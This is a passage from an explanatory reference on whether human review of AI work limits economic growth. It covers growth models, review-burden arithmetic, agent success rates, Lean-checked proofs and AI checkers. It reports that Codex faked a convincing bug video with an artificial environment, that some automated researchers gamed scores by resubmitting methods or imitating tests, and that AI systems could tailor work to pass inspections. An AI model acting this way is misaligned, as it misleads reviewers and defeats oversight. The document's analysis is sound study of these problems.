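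Both versions assume that the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti also simulate economies in which people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth rises for a time and then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks. The weak-link model implies the same pattern if human checking is permanent. But in the slower version, the permanent bottleneck makes no visible difference for the next 75 years, so no one could detect it from ordinary growth figures during that time.

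The faster version of the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate at the time, so an explosion before 2060 is better read as one about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. Jones and Tonetti have also revised the numbers. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives growth of 13% by 2040 in the faster version, up from almost 10%, while the slower version hardly changes.

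Growth of 30% a year would require much faster automation of human tasks than either version starts with. With an elasticity of 0.3 and stable income shares, the human share of tasks would have to fall by about 17% a year, ten times the historical rate. At an elasticity of 0.5, a fall of about 12% a year would be enough.

Jones takes a middle position in the essay, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. Jones thinks weak links will delay AI's effects without eliminating them, and that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. Jones took a paid post at Anthropic at the end of June, after completing the essay. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor, adds land, natural resources and slow organizational and political change as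 possible weak links.

### Objections to the weak-link model

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that an economist could have built Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago, because nothing in it is specific to AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labor that grows with investment and can do tasks alongside people and other machines. These workers would relieve the shortage of human labor that holds back growth in the model.

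But the model already lets machines completely replace people in any task the machines can do. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that ordinary machines cannot, including checking. The suggestion is therefore a more precise version of the disagreement about compute-scaled labor, and it doesn't settle it.

Coey's point about the direction of research is stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas real companies can aim their research at whatever limits their output. In the earlier example, with 900 units of AI labor and an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% improvement in reviewers' productivity raises effective labor by 0.92%, compared with 0.08% for a 1% increase in AI labor. A company in that position would have a strong incentive to direct its research at improving review rather than producing more drafts.

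But companies had the same kind of incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the historical automation rate already reflects their response. Targeted research would speed up automation beyond that rate only if AI made the research more productive, or if the remaining tasks were unusually easy to automate. Coey thinks AI may well improve research by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, but data from past decades can't show whether this is true.

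Coey also objects that the model has either a person or a machine do each task, while many people now work on tasks with AI. This objection applies especially well to review. If AI helped reviewers find mistakes faster, people would improve at their remaining tasks by more than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assumed, a figure they chose largely by introspection. In the version where people keep some tasks forever, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve at those tasks. A rate of 5% would therefore produce long-run growth of 5%, even with people still doing every check.

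Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts more of the model but disputes the timing. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whatever work the economy needs to grow. Jones and Tonetti had suggested that people would keep some tasks for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once humans are no longer the weak links.

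This argument is correct about the elasticity between AI and people, because once people do none of the essential tasks, their scarcity cannot limit output. Other inputs could still be weak links, and the post expects energy to be one, but an economy can build power stations, unlike experienced engineers. The prediction about 2030 is less convincing because it relies heavily on the rapid growth of AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model completes half the time, not the length of tasks whose results people would accept unchecked. Bayesian Investor makes a stronger point in noting that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

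Moll and Imas (2026) agree in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, which would be more than double the usual US rate but still far from explosive.

The critics have good reason to doubt the weak-link model's dates, which depend on past automation rates that AI could change, but less reason to doubt its mechanism. If people kept checking everything at about today's speed, producing more AI drafts would run into the limit that Jones and Tonetti describe, even if the drafts were excellent.

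### Measuring the elasticity for review

Economists could estimate the elasticity for review instead of borrowing one from trucks and computers. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, do something similar for the choice between workers and AI. Using AI involves a fixed cost, such as training or fine-tuning a model, and a running cost, so whether it is cheaper than a worker depends on how much of the task there is to do. They estimate both costs for computer vision, partly with a fine-tuning experiment, and derive the elasticity between labor and AI from these task-level costs instead of assuming one for the whole economy.

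The most informative study of review would be an experiment at a firm that randomly varied how much AI work each reviewer handled, while keeping the AI model and the type of work fixed. Researchers would then measure the value of everything the reviewers released, minus the cost of mistakes discovered later. This would take years in fields where mistakes are slow to appear.

The experiment would need to vary the workload enormously. In the earlier example, doubling AI labor from 9 to 18 raises effective labor to 17 if the elasticity is 0.3, 18 if it is 0.5 and 19 if it is 1. Those differences would be hard to detect in a real workplace. A hundredfold increase in AI labor would raise effective labor to 27, 92 and 631 respectively. Firms that give each engineer two AI assistants instead of one may therefore see excellent results that provide almost no evidence about what would happen with a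 hundred.

Researchers could run a cheaper test with company accounts, similar to the one Jones and Tonetti apply to computers. Suppose AI work becomes ten times cheaper relative to reviewers' wages. The ratio of review spending to AI spending should then rise about fivefold if the elasticity is 0.3, rise about threefold if it is 0.5, and stay the same if it is one. Researchers would need to record review hours separately, which is difficult when an engineer checks an AI system's code in the middle of other work.

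Economists would also have to separate the effects of cheaper AI from those of better AI. A new model that makes fewer mistakes reduces the need for review and also lowers the price of AI work. Spending on review might then stay flat even if the elasticity of substitution between AI and review is low, and an economist who ignored the improvement would conclude that AI was a good substitute for review. Legal rules could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If a regulator requires a doctor to sign every report, review hours will rise in step with AI output, and the elasticity will appear to be zero even if many of the signatures add nothing.

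## How fast is the need for human checking falling?

If an engineer has 40 seconds to check each hour of AI work, checking delays the work only when it takes longer than 40 seconds. Firms could therefore avoid a shortage of reviewers, whatever the elasticity of substitution, if the human time needed to check each piece of AI work kept falling. How fast it must fall depends on how fast the supply of AI work grows.

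### The rate needed to keep pace

Suppose that the number of reviewers stays fixed and that the amount of AI work grows by a factor of G each year. To release all of it, reviewers have to manage with 1/G as much time per unit, so each year the review burden must fall by

required fall = 1 − 1/G

| What AI work keeps pace with | Growth factor per year (G) | Required yearly fall in review burden |
|---|---|---|
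| An economy growing by 30% a year | 1.3 | 23% |
| World AI computing power in 2025 | 3 | 67% |
| World AI computing power, trend since 2022 | 3.3 | 70% |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4 | 75% |
| The trend since 2022, with efficiency tripling each year | 10 | 90% |
| The trend since 2022, with efficiency rising sixfold each year | 20 | 95% |

The trend since 2022 is the seven-month doubling time that Davidson and colleagues take from Epoch AI. The figures for 2025 and for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The last two rows are less certain because efficiency estimates usually measure how much compute developers need to train a model of a given ability, not how much work the model then does per chip.

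The amount of work that needs review may grow more slowly than any of the computing figures, because companies use many of their chips for training and newer models often use more computing power per task. Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies can keep quadrupling their computing power. Once they use most of the world's supply, spending on chips and data centers would have to more than double every year to keep that pace.

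The first row matters most for explosive growth. If AI did nearly all the work and equipment kept up, output could grow by 30% a year if the review burden fell by 23% a year, even though many chips would stand idle. With that yearly fall in the burden, a check that takes an hour today would have to take 16 minutes after five years. With a 70% yearly fall, it would have to take less than 10 seconds.

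### Longer tasks

The best-known estimates of time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Its latest estimates appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or rises about tenfold each year.

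Longer tasks reduce the review burden if checking time rises more slowly than task length. The next table is this reference's own calculation, which assumes that firms always give AI tasks as long as its time horizon and that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Review time when a task gets twice as long | Yearly fall in review burden |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 90% |
| Rises by 41% | 69% |
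| Rises by 70% | 42% |
| Doubles | None |

To keep pace with chips alone, review time could rise by no more than about 40% with each doubling in task length, and it could hardly rise at all if it also had to keep pace with a yearly tripling of efficiency. The relation probably varies a lot between kinds of work. Testing whether a program runs faster takes about as long whether somebody spent a day or a month writing it, but checking a 200-page safety analysis takes much longer than checking a 20-page one.

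### Why a 50% success rate reveals little about review

With a 50% success rate, reviewers still have to find out which attempts failed. If they spend v hours on each attempt, a share p of attempts succeeds, and firms discard the failures and run the task again, then

review hours per released task = v/p

Raising the AI's success rate, p, from 50% to 100% halves the review burden at most. A larger reduction requires less human checking time per attempt, v, through quicker or fewer checks. Reviewers will accept quicker checks only when failures are rare, and 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which AI succeeds half the time, are a poor guide to how rare failures are.

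*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimated that the length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time was only about an hour. If the model had been equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, the 80% figure would have been nearly four hours, so it must fail at some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. METR's method fits a smooth curve to success rates, and extending such a curve through these two points would give a 99% figure of roughly ten seconds. That number shouldn't be taken literally, but a firm that wanted to release work unread would care far more about the task lengths at which the model almost always succeeds than about those at which it succeeds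 half the time.

METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test set contained few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would take to do them. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are still estimates.

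*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in reliability.

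Most of METR's tasks also have answers that software can check, and human review matters least for such tasks. For its November update, METR added a few tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress. METR rated the design by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Having so few tasks makes it hard to estimate a rate of improvement.

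AI does worse on ordinary office work than the headline horizons suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while those extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. The size of that gap depends on how well the two kinds of task match, but its direction agrees with METR's and Epoch AI's results.

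### What OpenAI's researchers do with their agents

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

This ratio limits how much checking researchers can have done. Even if they did nothing else, they could have spent only 19 minutes reviewing each hour that an agent ran, or 5 minutes if they reviewed for a quarter of the day. Between the end of May and mid-August, either review time per agent hour fell by more than two thirds, or researchers spent more of the day reviewing, or they left more of the work unread. Only the first would show that AI work had become easier to check, and OpenAI's figures are not enough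 to determine which of the three happened.

Over the six months before the report, researchers still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They also decided what to work on and which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. Agents did best at jobs such as fixing problems with research infrastructure, probably partly because a researcher can see at once whether a broken experiment now runs. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

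The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents completed tasks without human help. The last column of the table gives v/p, assuming that reviewers spend the same time on every attempt.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Fall in review hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 50% |
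| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 63% |

The world's AI computing power doubles every seven months, which is also the time from March to October. On this calculation, the review burden for tasks of two to four hours fell just fast enough over that period to keep pace with growth in computing power, and the burden for longer tasks fell faster. Higher success rates can't sustain this for long, because even perfect success would offset only about eight more months of growth in computing power for the shorter tasks and about eleven for the longer ones. Any further fall would have to come from giving agents longer tasks or spending less time on each check.

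The estimates have other weaknesses. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may well be the tasks that are hardest for a person to check. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between August and October, they were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

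Spending on agents has grown faster than success rates. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. If every dollar of AI work had needed the same amount of review, a researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing in August would have spent nearly eight in October. Part of the increase reflects a move to more expensive models, so the volume of work may not have quadrupled. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone using $23,000 of AI a day reads most of its output.

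In answer to a hypothetical question in the November report, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. A team of six with agents would then be as good as a team of ten without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, August's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday would have made each person about four times as productive. The answers therefore imply that an agent's workday adds about a fifth of a human workday. This estimate is rough because it compares an opinion with a measurement from two months earlier, but it fits a workplace where people discard or redo much of what agents produce.

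### Trials that measure human time

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how much time AI saves software developers, allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. According to a summary of METR's work, *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Prompting, waiting, checking and correcting evidently took developers more time then than the AI saved them.

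Repeating the trial became difficult as AI improved, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes changing the design. Developers had come to expect a large speed-up from AI, so they were likely to keep tedious tasks out of a trial that might forbid it, and the tasks that remain understate the benefit. Many developers also now run several agents at once. If someone starts three agents and reviews each as it finishes, it is unclear how many minutes belong to which task. The same problem affects any attempt to time human review.

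A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids both problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. METR randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 45% reduction in human time.

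Less than ten months passed between the release of Opus 4.6 and the publication of the pilot, so human hours fell at a rate of 50% a year or more. That is well above the 23% needed for explosive growth, and it would match the growth in computing power if the two models were about six months apart. But the pilot covers a single task, which is unusually easy to check because anyone can time the script. The hours also include thinking and steering as well as review. The result is good evidence that better models save human time when the outcome can be timed, but weak evidence for anything else.

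METR has also looked at a whole company, Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

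A doubling of output would be surprising if human review already tightly limited AI research. But review could still impose a limit at a somewhat higher level of output, since a team can double its output by handing over the work that is easiest to check. Outsiders also have little evidence to judge from. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

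### One check for many steps

Firms can also reduce review by checking only the end of a chain of AI steps, as in the model by Demirer and colleagues. A simple calculation shows how much this could save. Suppose AI gets each step right with probability q, a chain has n steps, and one check of the end result takes v minutes. If one mistake spoils the chain and the AI then has to start again, the review time per released step is

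v / (n × q^n)

Longer chains spread each check over more steps but fail more often. The best length is close to 1/(1−q). In the table, each check is assumed to take ten minutes.

| Chance that a step is right | Best chain length | Chains that pass | Review time per released step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 steps | 35% | 2.9 minutes |
| 99% | 100 steps | 37% | 16 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1,000 steps | 37% | 1.6 seconds |

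The review burden falls about as fast as the error rate per step. If developers could cut errors by 70% a year, chaining alone would let reviewers keep pace with the growth in chips. Nearly two thirds of the AI's work would be wasted, but that is a sensible trade when computing power costs much less than reviewers.

This calculation optimistically assumes that checking the end of a thousand-step chain takes no longer than checking the end of a ten-step chain, and that every mistake along the way shows up in the final result. Both assumptions hold fairly well when the thing being checked is a script's speed, but not when it is a banking program, because an early step can introduce a security flaw that doesn't show up in any demonstration.

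Chains also have to run without interruption, because each time a person steps in partway, the steps before and after become separate chains, each requiring its own human labor. OpenAI found that researchers intervened in more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which suggests that many chains in AI research are still only a few hours long.

### Checking a sample

A factory doesn't test every bolt, and firms need not read every piece of AI work. If a share d of all pieces is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen pieces are all sound is

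(1 − d)^n

With d at 1% and n at 300, this is about 4.9%. So if a reviewer checks 300 random pieces and finds nothing wrong, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pieces are defective. The same 300 checks are almost as informative about ten million pieces as about ten thousand. The share of output that needs review could therefore fall as fast as output grows, and human time would no longer limit growth.

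Sampling works only if the AI is already reliable. It measures the defect rate without lowering it, and finding defects in a sample doesn't reveal which of the unchecked pieces are bad. At the October success rates for OpenAI's agents, a reviewer would almost certainly find a failure within the first ten checks and would then have to reject the whole batch or read all of it. Even with only three errors in 300 checks, the defect rate could be as high as 2.6%. If reviewers miss half of the defects in the pieces they check, a clean sample of the same size shows only that the rate is below 2%.

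A firm must also be content with a low rate of defects, however many that turns out to be. If it needs to keep the total number down, the sample has to grow in step with output:

| Pieces released | Defects possible at a rate of 1% | Clean checks needed to keep defects below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

For product descriptions or routine translations, knowing the error rate is usually enough, because each mistake does little harm and the benefits grow along with the number of mistakes. It isn't enough when a rare mistake could be disastrous. If one of 100,000 pieces of code could shut down a hospital network, 300 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

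Checks also reveal less when errors are clustered. Reviewers save time by checking many pieces from one project, since they have to learn its background only once. But if a wrong assumption at the start ruins everything in a project, 30 checks in each of ten projects amount to only ten independent checks. Even if all ten projects are clean, a quarter of the firm's projects could still be ruined. Choosing every piece at random from the firm's entire output solves this sampling problem, but the 1% of pieces that may still be defective could all be in one important product.

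The 300 checks also cover only the kind of work the firm sampled and the AI system that produced it. A firm with a thousand kinds of work would need 300,000 checks, and would have to repeat them whenever it switched models. Sampling therefore works best for large volumes of similar work. But research, where the feedback loops toward explosive growth would have to operate, consists mostly of work that nobody has done before.

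Sampling can fail altogether if an AI system adapts its work to the check. A system that can tell which pieces a person will inspect may do those better than the rest, and one trained to pass inspections may learn what inspectors overlook. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a small case in which Luu asked OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change, reported a test that confirmed it, and produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. When Luu repeated the steps by hand, the bug did not behave as shown, because Codex had built an artificial environment to fake that behavior. A reviewer who accepted videos as evidence would have passed the work. Luu still thinks Codex saved a lot of time, since its next answer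 was correct.

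## Can machines do the checking?

If software did the checking, AI work would no longer have to wait for human reviewers. Suppose that checking an hour of AI work takes v hours of another AI system's time and no human time at all. Then

usable AI work = cK_AI / (1 + v)

If checking takes three times as much compute as the work itself (v = 3), three quarters of the hardware goes to checking, but doubling the hardware still doubles the amount of work released. Even automatic checking that used a great deal of compute would therefore turn checked assistance into AI labor that scales with compute, as long as people were willing to rely on the result.

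### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine checking has gone furthest in mathematics. Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms of mathematics or from something the kernel has already accepted. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including AI-generated code, as "untrusted search". An AI system can make thousands of failed attempts at a proof without anyone having to read them.

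Human checking is much slower. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it intensively before one found a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to fix. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Since no mathematician can check every result they use, they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" that Lean relieves, because mathematicians can build on a formally checked result wherever it appeared.

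In 2026 three companies combined Lean with large teams of AI agents. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. Anthropic's agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is above 2. Axiom Math's agents wrote one for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The table combines Anthropic's figures with those in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

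| | Navier–Stokes | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | New proof, then a Lean version | Lean version of a known proof | Lean version of a known proof |
| Agents | About 10,000 | Dozens | Dozens |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | 11 days | 24 days |
| Amount written | 130 billion tokens | 13 million lines of Lean | 43.1 million lines of Lean |

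A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read all 130 billion tokens. Rechecking the work takes computing power rather than reading time. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, reports that an attempt to recheck the Fermat proof ran out of memory, and that a later attempt succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

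People still directed all three projects. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of them. After about 100 agents solved a related problem in around 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They later used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. At Anthropic, the mathematical guidance was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after switching to a platform from Peng's group that recorded which theorems depended on which others.

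Axiom's project took more people. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Even if all 31 had worked on each of the 24 days, they would have spent only 744 working days on 43.1 million lines. The formalization was also more thorough than earlier human review. Axiom found and had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof, along with many minor ones.

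### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof, but they might miss a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

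How much people have to check depends on the length of the statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they had almost nothing to check, because software confirmed that the agents had proved the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. The statement of the classification is much longer, since it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most not yet in Mathlib. An expert who read 100 lines an hour would need 56 hours for the definitions, compared with about 215 years for the full proof. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult definitions, and considered the existence of a proof the best evidence that those definitions were right.

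Skipping this step can mislead readers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed Lean had checked the main result would have been wrong about one time in eight.

In mathematics, the human time needed to check a proof can stay almost constant as proofs get longer, which is the most favorable case for growth. People still have to decide which theorems are worth proving, and new theories need new definitions.

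Some software allows the same kind of check. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this method because its main requirement is short: decompressing a file must give back the original. A bank's software has to meet thousands of requirements, many of them unwritten. Even if the code were proved to meet a written list of requirements, people would still have to check the list.

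### Research with a measurable target

Most research has nothing like Lean's kernel to check it, but some of it can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Public tests already existed for all ten. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

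The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the failures and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the chips they used for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

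The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from their scores and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They expect people to choose the tests, agents to search for methods, and people to refine the best ones. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, which suggests that the choice of tests mattered more than the choice of method.

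Choosing the tests takes skilled work. Each problem needed three to five, because agents that optimized for a single test found methods that did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test.

An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, had a similar outcome. Nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers. In both projects a program could score each attempt, so people could have run ten times as many agents without reading ten times as much output.

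### Research that needs judgment

Agents have done much worse when nobody can write such a program. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell good AI safety proposals from poor ones. An AI system wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

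On these pairs the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance and most other models were indistinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

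The test may understate what models can do. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and had no web search. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals in a pair answered different questions.

Human judgment was not very reliable either. Before discussion, and without selection for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. If experts disagree that often about ordinary proposals, the hours they spend reviewing may be a poor measure of how many bad ideas they stop. Such disagreement also makes it hard to tell when an AI judge is good enough to replace them.

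Two other studies compare AI judgment with later events. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models that had access only to research published up to 2025, and compared them with papers that researchers published in the same fields in 2026. The models chose similar problems and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so reviewers cannot use good writing as a sign of a good idea.

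In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed follow-up experiments, predicted the results and chose the experiment they considered most promising. They were better at proposing experiments than at judging them. The study found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose after judging its own proposals was better than the one it had written down first.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In a single year, AI solved Navier–Stokes but could barely beat a coin toss at ranking research proposals, so there is clearly a gap. It is harder to show that the gap is growing, because the tests of judgment are new and imprecise, and METR's researchers have seen some progress in experimental design. But there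 is good reason to expect it to grow, because tasks with an automatic check have two advantages over tasks without one. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts, and the model can use the check while it works. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its own hypotheses.

### Why more AI checkers may not help

When no program can test whether work is correct, firms could have several AI systems check it. If each system misses 20% of errors, independently of the others, two together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. A firm could then reach almost any standard of accuracy by buying more chips to run more checks.

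Now suppose that half of these misses are blind spots that all the systems have in common. Then 10% of errors get past every checker. Each system also misses one in nine of the remaining errors, so the share that gets past k checkers is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^k

| Number of AI checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if half the misses are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
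| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

If AI checkers share blind spots, a second checker is useful but a fourth adds almost nothing. If one piece of AI work in ten contained an error, about 1% of all pieces would still be wrong after any number of checks. Where a rare mistake could be disastrous, people would have to read everything themselves, because the AI checkers would give no clue where the remaining errors are.

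Extra checkers also reject more good work. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces, and one rejection is enough to block a piece, ten independent checkers block 40% of them. If the firm throws rejected work away, it wastes only computing power, but if a person looks at each case, the extra rejections add to the human review work.

Taking a majority vote among copies of one model has the same weakness, because the copies would mostly give the same answer. A majority of 101 judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time if the judges were independent.

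The share of misses that AI systems have in common is crucial, but there is little evidence on it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) comes closest to measuring it. In that study, models chose between possible next steps in 80 pairs drawn from 19 machine-learning papers. The models had some stable preferences that differed from those of the papers' authors, and different models partly agreed on them. This suggests that switching to another company's model gives less independence than it might seem to. But the authors' choices were not necessarily right, so the disagreements can't be counted as errors.

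A firm could measure the overlap by planting known errors in AI work and counting how many get past both checkers. In the example above, about 4% would get through if the checkers were independent, and 11% if half their misses were common to both. People can plant only the kinds of error they think of, so the test would not reveal a blind spot that they share with the checkers.

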